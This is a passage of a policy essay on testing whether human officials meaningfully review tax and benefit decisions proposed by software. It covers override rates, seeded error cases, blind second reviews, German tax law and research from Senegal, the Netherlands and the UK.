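A reversal did not necessarily mean that the person owed nothing. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency said that in most reversed cases people had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. The agency also reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often failed to do. Some of those claimants may have committed fraud. The 44% is therefore the share of findings that the state could not uphold, which is still very high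 for accusations that an investigator had handled.

### Does a low override rate prove nominal review?

Office A shows that a high approval rate doesn't prove that officials are simply deferring to the system, though critics sometimes overlook this. For example, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) describes the frequent agreement of police officers in Durham, England, with a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as a classic case of automation bias. But if the ratings were good, officers who had thought hard about each suspect would have agreed with most of them too.

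A low override rate is some evidence of nominal review, because nominal review almost always produces a low rate, while careful review does so only if the software is accurate. Suppose an assessor initially considers careful and nominal review equally likely and sees a 50% chance that the software is accurate. After seeing a low override rate, the assessor should put the probability of nominal review at 1 / (1 + 0.5), or about 67%, which is a reason to investigate further but well short of proof.

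The authority's claim that its system is accurate also needs evidence. Approvals can't provide it, because the dispute is about whether officials would have noticed an error. The claim is most believable for simple calculations, such as a £100 penalty for a late return, though even there the recorded filing date could be wrong. It is less believable when a proposal depends on whether two records belong to the same person, or on why a taxpayer made a mistake. Better evidence would come from cases seeded with known errors, or from having officials decide cases without first seeing the software's answer.

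Proving that the software is accurate would not show that officials are meaningfully involved, since a decision is still solely automated if an official approves a correct proposal without reading it. An official who reads every file is meaningfully involved, even if they agree with every proposal.

The EDPS would disagree about that last official, because it defines meaningful oversight as involvement that improves the quality of decisions, and perfect software would leave nothing to improve. That definition suits an authority deciding whether its reviews are worth the money, but it is less suited to judging whether a person took part in a decision.

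### What comparisons can show

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests tracking how often reviewers reject an algorithm's output and treating that rate as a "starting point for further investigation". Comparisons of this rate are most useful when the software's error rate should be the same on both sides, because any difference then probably comes from the officials.

Suppose officials receive cases at random from the same queue, and most override 2% of proposals but one overrides none. If that official has handled only 100 cases, this could easily be luck, which would produce no overrides about 13% of the time. Over 500 cases, the chance falls to about 1 in 24,000. Either the official is missing errors that colleagues catch, or the colleagues are changing correct proposals. Reading some of the colleagues' overrides should show which. The comparison is much weaker if managers give the difficult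 cases to particular people.

Changes in the override rate over time can help if the assessor knows what else changed. If the rate falls from 6% to 2% in the month that managers double the daily target, and the software and the mix of cases stay the same, officials are probably missing more errors. If it falls just after a software update, the new version may make fewer errors.

An override rate is more informative when the authority knows how many proposals were wrong. Suppose a bank reports some customers' interest twice, and the authority later works out that 10% of that month's proposals were wrong. If officials overrode only 2% of all the proposals that month, they caught at most a fifth of the errors.

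The assessor can also compare override rates between different kinds of cases. Officials should normally change proposals more often when the taxpayer has sent an explanation than when the taxpayer has not. If the rates are the same, the officials may not be reading the explanations, although the software may already have taken them into account. It also helps to separate overrides that lower the tax from those that raise it, and to look at the amounts, because a £5 correction and a £5,000 correction each count as one override.

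The tax authority should be careful how it uses these comparisons. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that monitoring reviewers can make them less willing to question an algorithm. The Polish counsellors' fear of the ministry's checks suggests the same. A minimum override rate would create the opposite problem, because officials short of overrides at the end of the month could change correct proposals to reach it.

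## Tests that show whether review changes decisions

The override rate is hard to interpret because nobody knows how many of the proposals were wrong. To get around this, a tax authority can deliberately put some wrong proposals in the queue or have someone else decide the same cases independently. Such tests take more work than counting overrides, but they measure what officials add to a decision.

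### Seeded cases

A seeded case is a test case with a known error, placed in the normal queue to see whether officials find it. An authority can run the test in five steps:

1. It lists errors that its software has really made, using successful appeals, complaints and past corrections.
2. It builds fictional cases around them. In one, the software might tax a plumber on interest from Spain although the file contains a bank letter naming her mother as the owner.
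3. It adds similar cases in which the proposal is correct, because an official who rejected everything would catch every error.
4. It releases the cases gradually and blocks every letter, bill and payment that they would produce.
5. It counts an error as caught only if the official's correction would have changed the outcome in time. Writing "looks odd" in the notes and then approving the bill doesn't count.

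Suppose officials catch 30 of 50 seeded errors. The detection rate is 60%, but the 95% interval (the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well) runs from about 46% to 72%. Officials might therefore be missing anywhere from just over a quarter to more than half of such errors. With 200 seeded errors and the same detection rate, the interval narrows to between 53% and 67%.

A result of zero can be informative even with a small sample. If officials catch none of 60 seeded errors, the rate at which they catch such errors is probably below 5%. If the rate were exactly 5%, the chance of missing all 60 would be about 4.6% (0.95^60).

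These calculations treat every case as a separate trial. If five officials receive ten errors each, three of them might catch all of theirs and the other two none. The total is still 30 out of 50, but it depends on the habits of only five people, so the interval understates the true uncertainty. Spreading the cases over more officials reduces this problem.

The main weakness of seeded cases is that the authority can only plant errors it has thought of. Michigan's unemployment agency would probably not have planted a case with wrongly averaged wages, because it thought the averaging was correct. A fictional taxpayer also can't answer the phone, so someone running the test has to answer as the taxpayer. Otherwise, officials who would normally call will look worse than they are.

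A missed error doesn't show what went wrong either. The official may have been rushed or may never have opened the bank's letter, so the assessor has to ask afterwards.

### A second review without the machine's proposal

A second review uses real cases, so it can reveal errors that nobody thought to plant. The authority draws a random sample of finished reviews and removes the software's proposal, the risk score and the first official's notes. An experienced official then decides each case from the evidence. If the two officials disagree, a third person decides the case without knowing who gave which answer.

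Suppose an office handles 40,000 proposals a year and its officials override 800. Second reviewers examine 400 of the 39,200 approved proposals and find that 24, or 6%, were wrong. At that rate, officials would have missed about 2,350 errors over the year. If all 800 overrides were right, they caught 800 of roughly 3,150 errors, or 25%. Allowing for sampling error, the detection rate is between about 19% and 33%. The office should also have some overrides reviewed, since a few may have been mistakes.

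The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends that more than one person independently oversee decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, and that organisations record how often they agree. It also suggests auditing a fixed share of decision logs, such as 10%, which for this office would be 4,000 cases. Reading a log is much quicker than deciding a case again, so an office could audit many logs and re-decide fewer cases. The checklist is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions and doesn't bind national tax authorities.

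Two officials can agree and both be wrong, especially if they had the same training and worked from the same incomplete file. The best remedy is to compare their decisions with an outside benchmark. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) did this in *Discretion versus algorithms*, a study of a property tax census in Senegal's capital. They varied how far the valuations relied on officials or on algorithms, then compared the results with real estate assessors' values. Algorithms were more accurate and treated owners more equally, and fully rule-based valuation did better than a mixture of rules and officials' judgement.

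Without the assessors' values, the researchers could have shown that officials changed the valuations but not that the changes made them worse. Valuing a house is a different task from finding out why someone left income off a return, so the result doesn't show that officials would do equally badly at the second task.

### A judgement recorded before the proposal appears

In its draft guidance, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests having reviewers make some decisions before the algorithm does, then comparing the answers. Psychologists call this kind of technique cognitive forcing. In a tax office, the official first reads the evidence and records an answer. The system locks that answer and shows the algorithm's proposal, and the official then makes a final decision.

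Suppose officials do this for 400 cases and their first answer differs from the software's in 40. An expert later works out which answer was right in each of those 40.

| What the official did | Software was right | Official's first answer was right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the software's answer | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Kept the first answer | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| **Total** | **20** | **20** | **40** |

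The final decision was right in 26 of the 40 cases. It would have been right in 20 if officials had approved every proposal unread, and in 20 if they had ignored the software, so review improved the decisions. But officials had the right answer in all 20 cases where the software was wrong, and they gave it up in 12 of them. More training in tax law would do little to prevent such errors, because the officials already knew the answer. The office needs to find out why they abandoned it.

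This test takes little extra work, since officials have to read the evidence anyway, but it changes how they work. Someone who has to write down an answer will probably read more carefully than someone who can click "approve", so the test may make the normal process look better than it is. The authority can check for this by randomly assigning cases to the new order or the usual one and having experts examine a sample of both. The test also misses any error that the official and the software both make.

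### Random returns that the software did not select

If officials see only returns that software flagged as suspicious, they may start to assume that something is wrong with each one. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests mixing in random cases that the algorithm did not select, so that reviewers cannot blindly trust its choices. The tax authority should present these returns in the same format as the others and not reveal which ones were random until the official has decided.

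Suppose officials examine 200 such returns and propose extra tax on 40, but experts uphold only four of the 40. The officials are probably treating a return's presence in the queue as evidence against the taxpayer. The four real errors also give a rough idea of how often the software misses errors. They make up 2% of the sample, but the interval runs from about 0.8% to 5%, so we can conclude little more than that such errors are uncommon.

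Random cases also help evaluate how cases are selected. In its August 2025 letter to the Dutch tax administration, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommended using a random sample as a reference to check whether a selection tool picks out some group too often. It also expected the administration to be able to show that risk selection finds more violations than random checks alone would.

This test burdens people whom the authority would otherwise have left alone. Officials can reduce that burden by first checking the information the authority already holds, and writing to the taxpayer only if it raises a real question.

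### Senegal's experiment with tax audits

Researchers in Senegal used random cases in a much larger field experiment that compared tax inspectors' choices of whom to audit with an algorithm's. Inspectors had previously chosen all the audits themselves, using a few rules of thumb such as avoiding recently audited firms.

*How to target enforcement at scale* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022) describes the researchers' algorithm, which gave each firm a risk score based on two kinds of warning signs: differences between its tax declarations and outside data, such as customs records, and figures that were unusual compared with similar firms. The researchers used a fixed formula that inspectors could understand. They avoided machine learning, partly because Senegal had few records of past audits to learn from.

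For full audits, in which a team visits the firm, each tax unit chose half the cases and the rest came from the risk score. For desk audits, which one inspector does from the office, the inspector chose 45% of the cases, 45% came from the risk score and 10% were random. In a randomly chosen subset of desk audits, the inspector also received details of the firm's main risks. Slides from the research programme, EDI (2018), report 52 inspectors in seven tax centres.

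*Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) found that audits chosen by the algorithm were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than those chosen by inspectors, and detected 47% less evasion. They were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. The researchers calculated that even a machine-learning algorithm would have raised detected evasion only moderately.

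The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The 2022 version found that inspectors were only four percentage points less likely to start the algorithm's cases, and that evasion was similar as a share of firms' turnover. An earlier abstract of the later paper, also by Bachas and colleagues, put the difference in detected evasion at 89%. Reyes Retana and Smith (2026) reproduced all the later paper's main results from its data and code in a World Bank review also titled *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*. That makes a calculation error less likely, but doesn't settle what caused the gap.

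Some of the 47% may reflect how hard the inspectors worked rather than how well they chose cases. The same inspectors carried out both kinds of audit, and they could work harder on the cases they had picked, although their managers pressed them to treat all cases equally. An authority repeating the experiment should, if it can, hide from the inspectors who selected each case.

Data availability probably mattered as well. In the 2022 results, audits selected by the risk score were more likely than those selected by inspectors to uncover evasion at firms covered by outside data, but less likely at other firms. HMRC receives details of millions of foreign accounts, so its inspectors might have a smaller advantage over a risk score, or none. The extra information about risks made inspectors more likely to start an audit but didn't significantly increase what they found.

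The experiment shows that a working tax authority can divide real cases between people and software and measure the difference. But it measured how well officials choose whom to audit, so it can't show whether they would notice a wrong tax bill.

### Random variation in the time allowed

An authority that suspects its officials are too rushed can give randomly chosen cases more time and see whether officials catch more errors in them. In a similar experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly varied the suggested completion dates of individual cases. The dates raised the share of cases finished on time by about four percentage points.

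In the same experiment, an algorithm replaced managers in assigning cases to some analysts, and timely completion fell by five points. Managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts, which the algorithm did not do. Ferreira and Cermeño León measured whether analysts finished on time, not whether they were right, so their study doesn't establish how deadlines affect mistakes.

A tax authority can find out whether extra time helps officials catch errors by combining the time test with seeded cases. Suppose officials catch 45 of 100 seeded errors in the usual 30 minutes and 60 of 100 in an hour. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 29. Extra time probably helps, but the authority can't tell whether it helps a little or a lot. With half as many cases and the same catch rates, the interval would include zero.

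The authority should compare reviews done in the usual time with reviews allowed an extra half-hour. It should never test less than the usual time, so that no real taxpayer gets a worse review because of the test. It should also record how long officials spend on each review, because they may finish early and use the extra time for other work. In that case, a small difference in results wouldn't show that time is unimportant.

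### The Dutch regulator's advice on testing

The draft guidance from Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends testing before and after an algorithm goes into use. Before launch, the organisation should try the process with its reviewers to find out how long they need, what knowledge they lack and which relevant facts the algorithm leaves out. It can then record the results in its data protection impact assessment. Walking through reviews with staff may require artificial data.

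The regulator suggests recurring "mystery shopping" after launch, in which the organisation seeds cases with misleading data or results and checks whether reviewers disagree with them. Reviewers should also regularly decide a case entirely without the algorithm, and can receive feedback on their accuracy. The organisation should track complaints, objections and requests for human intervention. The final guidance of July 2025 still calls for continuous monitoring with measures such as override rates, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

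The draft suggests using control questions and varying how results are presented to stop reviews from becoming routine. It also warns that changing the presentation can change the decision, and that the organisation must still treat people equally. A tax office that shows reviewers a risk score for one taxpayer and a written explanation for another should therefore check that this difference doesn't lead it to tax them differently.

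Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) collects similar suggestions from respondents to the regulator's consultation. One useful idea was to let reviewers record that they disagree with an algorithm, so that outside supervisors can later see how a decision came about. Combined with a seeded case, such a record would show whether an official missed the error or saw it but felt unable to act.

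The ICO's *Human review*, part of the UK regulator's audit toolkit, also lists mystery shopping with misleading information as an option. The Dutch draft doesn't set a minimum number of test cases or an acceptable detection rate, so a tax authority has to choose and defend its own figures.

### Protecting taxpayers during a test

The authority should never attach a deliberately wrong proposal to a real taxpayer's live file, because an official who misses it could send that person a wrong bill. The EDPS checklist recommends planting anomalies only when this neither affects individuals nor harms the reviewers' performance. Fictional cases meet the first condition if the authority has checked that nothing from them can be sent outside it. At 30 minutes each, 300 fictional cases still take 150 hours that officials could have spent on real ones. The authority must also keep the fictional cases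 out of its statistics and the software's training data.

Second reviews raise a different problem because they uncover errors that affect real people. Where possible, the authority should do these reviews before sending the bills, and it should correct every error it finds. If 24 errors in 400 cases suggest that more than 2,000 other taxpayers have wrong bills, the authority has good reason to look for those taxpayers as well as correcting the sample.

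### When officials know about the tests

Officials may recognise a fictional taxpayer from the lack of past returns or an unusually new reference number. After the test, but before announcing the results, the authority can give officials a list of real and fictional cases and ask which ones they had suspected were fictional. Suppose they caught 30 of the 50 seeded errors, including all 10 in cases they had recognised as fictional. They caught only 20 of the other 40, so the detection rate for cases they believed were real was 50%, not 60%.

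Officials who know that tests are under way may also review every case more carefully. This is good for taxpayers, but the tests then don't measure how officials review cases when they aren't being tested. Secret tests would avoid this problem but seriously damage trust, and the GDPR protects officials' personal data as well as taxpayers'. A reasonable compromise is to announce that seeded cases will appear during the year without saying when. If the tests continue at a low rate every year, being tested becomes part of normal working conditions.

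Attention can also fade over time, which a week-long test would miss. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they oversaw an AI learning assistant used by 159 students. Each week, the tutors had to give feedback on at least five student conversations with the assistant. The tutors found the work repetitive and doubted that their feedback made a difference.

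The researchers then added a software filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review. This made the work more stimulating, and tutors liked being able to share examples with one another. But they still doubted their influence, understandably, because their feedback was used to update the assistant only once. The study was small and did not measure missed errors, but it gives a tax office a reason to spread its tests over several months and to tell officials what happened to the errors they reported.

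Results for individual officials need particular care. If an official catches two of four seeded errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 85%, so ranking officials by these results would mostly reflect chance. Ranking could also discourage officials from questioning the software, an effect of monitoring that Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns about. Respondents to its consultation added that organisations may shift responsibility for errors to individual reviewers when wider choices caused them.

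An authority can avoid much of this by reporting results by team and not using them in appraisals. But if an official misses every error, the authority should check more of that official's real cases, to protect the taxpayers and to find out whether the official needs more time, training or access to a document.

### A test plan for an office with 40,000 proposals a year

Suppose 20 reviewing officials handle 40,000 proposals a year and spend about 30 minutes on each, or 20,000 hours. In January and February, the office agrees the rules with staff representatives, assesses the data protection risks and checks that no test letter can be sent out. It also writes down how it will respond to a bad result. For example, if officials catch fewer than half of the seeded errors of one type, it will hold back bills of that type until someone has checked them again.

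From March to August, the office runs the first four tests in the table. The hours are based on the assumption that building a fictional case and settling a disagreement each take an hour.

| Test | Size | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded cases | 200 wrong proposals and 100 correct ones | 450 |
| Second review without the proposal | 400 approved proposals and 100 overrides | 300 |
| Judgement recorded first | 400 proposals | 80 |
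| Random unselected returns | 200 returns | 100 |
| Extra time, only if needed | 200 wrong proposals and 100 correct ones, half of them with an hour allowed | 1,525 |

The first four tests take 930 hours, about 5% of the time the office spends on reviews. In six months, each official sees 15 fictional cases among about 1,000 real proposals, so the fictional ones shouldn't be easy to spot.

The time test takes many hours because the office also has to allow an hour for some real proposals. Otherwise, officials would be able to recognise the fictional cases by their longer time limit. Allowing an hour for 2,000 real proposals accounts for 1,000 of the 1,525 hours. The office therefore runs the test in the autumn only if officials have missed many errors and there are signs in the logs or interviews that they were rushed.

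Suppose that by September the results show officials caught 60% of the seeded errors, but the second review suggests they catch only 25% of real ones. The seeded errors were most likely too easy. The office should rely on the lower figure for now and build next year's fictional cases from the errors its second reviewers found.

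## Deciding where human review belongs

If an office learns that its officials catch only a quarter of the software's real errors, it has to change something. It can give them fewer cases, send them only the cases that need judgement, admit that software makes the decisions, or stop using the software. The right choice depends largely on why the reviews failed.

### Four ways to respond

Fewer cases and more time will help if officials are rushed. An office with 20 officials might have 20,000 hours a year to review 40,000 proposals, or 30 minutes for each. If a proper review takes 45 minutes, the office needs 30,000 hours. It must either hire ten more officials or cut proposals to about 26,700 and leave some tax uncollected. HMRC made a similar choice when it capped new enquiries in its second child benefit rollout. But extra time achieves little if officials let errors through because they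 can't see the taxpayer's letter or expect to be blamed for overriding the software.

The office could instead spend the same number of hours reviewing only the cases where judgement matters. If 24,000 of the proposals depend only on a date or a sum, software can decide those, and officials will have 75 minutes for each of the other 16,000. However, a difficult case that the software misclassifies as simple will never reach an official unless there is another route to human review.

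If the authority treats decisions as automated, that means telling taxpayers that software made them and giving taxpayers a real chance to object. UK law already requires such safeguards, and Dutch law allows automation where officials have little discretion. The authority can no longer claim that an official makes every decision, but taxpayers learn that nobody has looked at their case, which gives them a reason to speak up. The authority must also test how officials handle objections, or it may only have moved a review in name only to a later stage.

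Stopping use of a system is the best choice when no realistic amount of review would make it acceptable. Michigan's investigators could not have fixed fraud findings based on averaged wages while their agency considered the averaging correct. But stopping has drawbacks, since the old method also made mistakes and some fraud will go undetected. An authority can often stop using one rule or data source and keep the rest.

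### How German law divides the work

Germany's tax code has divided work between software and officials since January 1, 2017. Lawmakers wanted full automation to make up for a growing shortage of staff, according to *Wie holen wir die mehr als 800 Millionen Euro echte Steuerschulden rein?* (2025), an answer from Berlin's finance department (Senatsverwaltung für Finanzen) to a member of the city's parliament.

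Section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code of Germany lets tax offices assess, correct or cancel a tax entirely by computer unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. Together with sections 88 and 150, it gives a return four ways to reach an official:

- The risk management system flags the return, and an official must then check it.
- The system picks the return at random. It must send officials a "sufficient number" of random cases for a full review.
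- An official selects the return.
- The taxpayer writes in a field on the form that exists for this purpose.

The income tax and VAT forms have had a free-text field since the 2017 tax year. PwC's *Steuerfalle Freitextfeld?* (2025) explains that taxpayers should use it to report facts that add to or differ from the other entries. The field matters because figures that employers and others must send to the tax office count as the taxpayer's own unless the taxpayer says otherwise. If an employer reports wages that a worker never received and the worker leaves the field empty, the software can treat the wrong figure as the worker's own statement.

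The field may also be the worker's only chance to be heard before the assessment. German tax offices should normally let taxpayers comment before departing from a return to the taxpayer's disadvantage, but they may skip this step when they decide by computer. The worker can still appeal an automated assessment afterwards, like any other, according to Legal 500's *Germany Tax Disputes* (2025).

The code also covers a question that divided the Australian judges in *Pintarich*, which was whether a decision can exist if no official has reached a conclusion. When a computer issues a decision with no human involvement, German law treats the decision-making as complete once the processing ends. The German text, published by Haufe, calls this decision-making *Willensbildung*, the forming of a will. A German tax office would therefore struggle to disown a fully automated assessment by arguing that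 no official had reached a conclusion. The Australian letter would be a harder case under this rule, because an official had typed in some of the details.

The weakness of the German rules is that they specify when an official must review a return but not how much time the official should have. They don't define a "sufficient number" of random cases either, and the authorities can keep the details of the system secret if publishing them would endanger lawful and consistent taxation. In 2016 the trade union ver.di complained that the lawmakers had carefully avoided setting staffing requirements. It also pointed out that senior authorities could tell officials which cases not to check, which could limit the officials' freedom to select cases. The law professor Markus Heinzten argues that the constitution forbids cutting staff so far that they can no longer do the required checks.

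Automation has not yet greatly reduced staffing in German tax offices, which had about 97,600 staff in 2022 and 96,900 in 2024, according to figures the federal government gave parliament (Bundesregierung, 2025). In the state of Baden-Württemberg, the share of income tax cases that software handled alone rose from 12.6% in 2022 to 15.9% in 2024, according to Finanzministerium Baden-Württemberg's *Leistungsbilanz 2024* (2025). The state government told the state parliament, the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, that the share reached 18% in 2025 and that this processing used a risk management system, not AI.

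However, the total number of these cases grew by almost 14% between 2022 and 2024, so the number that software did not handle alone rose from about 3.6 million to 3.9 million. Automation therefore slowed the growth of the officials' workload but did not reverse it. These figures don't show how carefully the officials examined the returns.

### The Kafka button

The German rule that officials can select cases resembles van Eck's "Kafka button" and has the same limit, since an official has to notice the case first. The free-text field lets taxpayers trigger a review themselves, even if no official has looked at the case. But they have to know that something is wrong and explain it when they file, and people who don't understand the form are the least likely to do so.

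Van Eck would therefore also give every citizen a "pilot", a named official they could contact directly. This would help people who don't know which form or agency they need, but it would be expensive. The Netherlands has 11 million tax returns a year, so even one pilot for every 2,000 returns would mean 5,500 pilots.

Pilots would also have to deal with errors that have spread to other agencies. Other Dutch agencies must use the income figure set by the tax administration, so a wrong figure can reduce someone's benefits as well as raise their tax. Taking the case out of the tax system doesn't correct the figure in those agencies' records. Van Eck proposes letting people discuss a decision before other agencies receive it, and requiring those agencies to correct their own records afterwards.

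Giving taxpayers a button to ask for an official need not overwhelm an office. If 10% of the 24,000 people with automated decisions in the earlier example used it, staff would have 18,400 cases instead of 16,000, and the average time available for each would fall from 75 minutes to 65.

### Ben Green's case against relying on oversight

All these arrangements assume that officials can correct the software's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world and found that they generally assumed this too. Studies of judges, other officials and lay people suggest that this assumption is often false. People tend to override algorithms in ways that make decisions worse, explanations can make them trust wrong advice more, and training reduces automation bias without removing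 it.

Part of the problem is that governments often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff do, then ask the same staff to judge when its predictions are wrong.

Green therefore argues that oversight rules can do harm by making a flawed system look safe. An agency can praise its algorithm as objective, then answer critics by saying that a person makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, that person gets the blame. After a facial recognition error led to the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Even perfect oversight of individual cases can't justify an unjust system. For example, careful reviewers would not have made the Dutch benefits office's use of nationality lawful.

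Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm before using it for important decisions. An agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and show, through experiments with the people who will use it, that they can oversee it and make better decisions with it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green would ban some uses outright. For the rest, the starting point would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how far tests show that the algorithm can be trusted.

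| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm makes most or all decisions | People decide, using the algorithm only if research shows that it helps |
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | People decide, using the algorithm only if research shows that it helps | People decide alone |

Much of Green's evidence comes from predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. No document can settle those in advance, but documents can settle many tax questions, so tax reviews may work better than these studies suggest. The research also predates today's AI. But both points are reasons to test the reviews, as Green asks.

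Public approval is harder to apply to tax decisions because publishing how selection tools work could help people avoid checks. A tax authority could still publish how many errors its officials catch without revealing what triggers a check.

### What a person can add

Green accepts that some decisions need human discretion. One reason is hardship. Section 163 of the Fiscal Code of Germany allows a tax office to charge less if the full amount would be inequitable in the individual case. Nobody can list all such cases in advance, so an official has to weigh the circumstances. This helps only if the official has the power to act, which officials often lacked in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

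Unusual facts are another reason to have a person review a case. Nezhad Nisi, Daly and Dechesne (2025), in *Ethics in AI Use for Tax Administration*, argue that AI systems don't understand context and may produce harmful decisions in circumstances their designers did not foresee. This applies most clearly to fixed rules and risk scores. A language model can read an explanation that nobody anticipated, so this reason may weaken as the technology improves.

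Better technology does less to weaken the accountability argument for human review. A taxpayer who faces a serious decision can reasonably expect someone to answer for it. Green's Detroit example shows how this can go wrong if only the most junior person has to answer. The official should answer for how they handled the case, and the managers who chose the software and set the workload should answer for the system.

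People may also want a person to hear them, even if the bill stays the same. German law partly supports this interest by requiring tax offices to consider facts in the taxpayer's favour, according to the parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, 2026). An openly automated bill, followed by a proper conversation with anyone who objects, would respect this interest better than an official who signs without reading the taxpayer's explanation.

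### How the public reacts to a rubber stamp

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,198 people in the UK that gives some idea of how the public sees nominal review. Each participant read three imaginary scenarios, about tax, welfare benefits and bail, each in one of five randomly chosen versions. In one version, people did the work, slowly and with some mistakes. In another, AI made the work faster and cheaper. The other three described the same benefits but each added a problem: dependence on the AI, decisions that were hard to challenge, or secrecy about how the AI worked.

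In the tax scenario about challenging decisions, a human auditor officially had to sign every assessment. After staff cuts, the auditors had too many assessments to review and approved most without reading them. AI also made the first decision on objections, and taxpayers could reach a human only through a slow and expensive lawsuit.

After each scenario, participants rated their trust in government and their sense of having lost control, both from 1 to 7.

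| Tax scenario | Trust in government | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| People do the work | 3.31 | 3.98 |
| AI brings benefits | 3.72 | 4.33 |
| AI brings benefits, but auditors rubber-stamp and objections are difficult | 2.74 | 5.42 |

People trusted the government more when AI worked well, although they felt less in control. Rubber-stamping and difficult objections lowered trust by more than well-functioning AI had raised it. However, the scenario combined unread assessments with AI-run objections and costly lawsuits, and described the result as a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus", so the study can't show how much of the reaction was due to the lack of staff. It also can't show whether people would prefer openly automated decisions with an easy route to a human over a nominal review, because no version described such decisions.

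### A late-filing penalty

The plumber from Leeds files her return two weeks late, and HMRC's software charges her £100. An official who signs off such a simple penalty adds almost nothing. HMRC should treat the penalty as automated, say so in the letter, and have an official consider any excuse, such as a stay in hospital, before she has to pay.

This also makes better use of staff. Signing 100,000 penalties at two minutes each takes about 3,300 hours. If 5,000 people offer an excuse, staff could spend 40 minutes on each case in the same time. HMRC should still check a random sample of the other penalties in case the software has recorded some filing dates wrongly.

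A small change in the law can make a similar penalty unsuitable for this treatment. In Germany, the tax office must generally impose a penalty if an annual return arrives more than 14 months after the end of the year. For shorter delays it has discretion, but it must consider how often the person has filed late before, even if the return leads to a refund, according to PwC's *Festsetzung eines Verspätungszuschlags zur Umsatzsteuer in Erstattungsfällen* (2026), a summary of a federal tax court ruling. Software can count the late returns, but an official should decide how much weight to give them if the person was ill in two of those years.

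### A disputed residence case

Lena, a fictional hairdresser in Liverpool, receives child benefit. Airline data shows her flying to Lisbon in March but not coming back, because the airline misspelled her name on the return flight. She is self-employed, so there are no employer's payroll records to show that she is still working in the UK.

HMRC should not let software stop Lena's payments in this case. The match is weak evidence, and a later correction won't help her pay this month's rent. An official should tell her what the record shows, look for recent signs that her business is active, and accept a letter from her child's school as evidence. If she did spend five months in Lisbon caring for her father, the official also has to decide whether her absence was temporary under the benefit rules.

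Software can still close an enquiry and keep paying when it finds reliable evidence that a claimant lives in the UK, since a mistake in that direction doesn't leave a family without money. If HMRC has too few trained officials for the remaining cases, it should open fewer of them. And if it can't properly review self-employed claimants, it should stop using travel matches for that group until it can.

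If Lena doesn't answer HMRC's letter, the official should try to reach her another way, perhaps by phone or through the school, before treating her silence as evidence that she has left the country.
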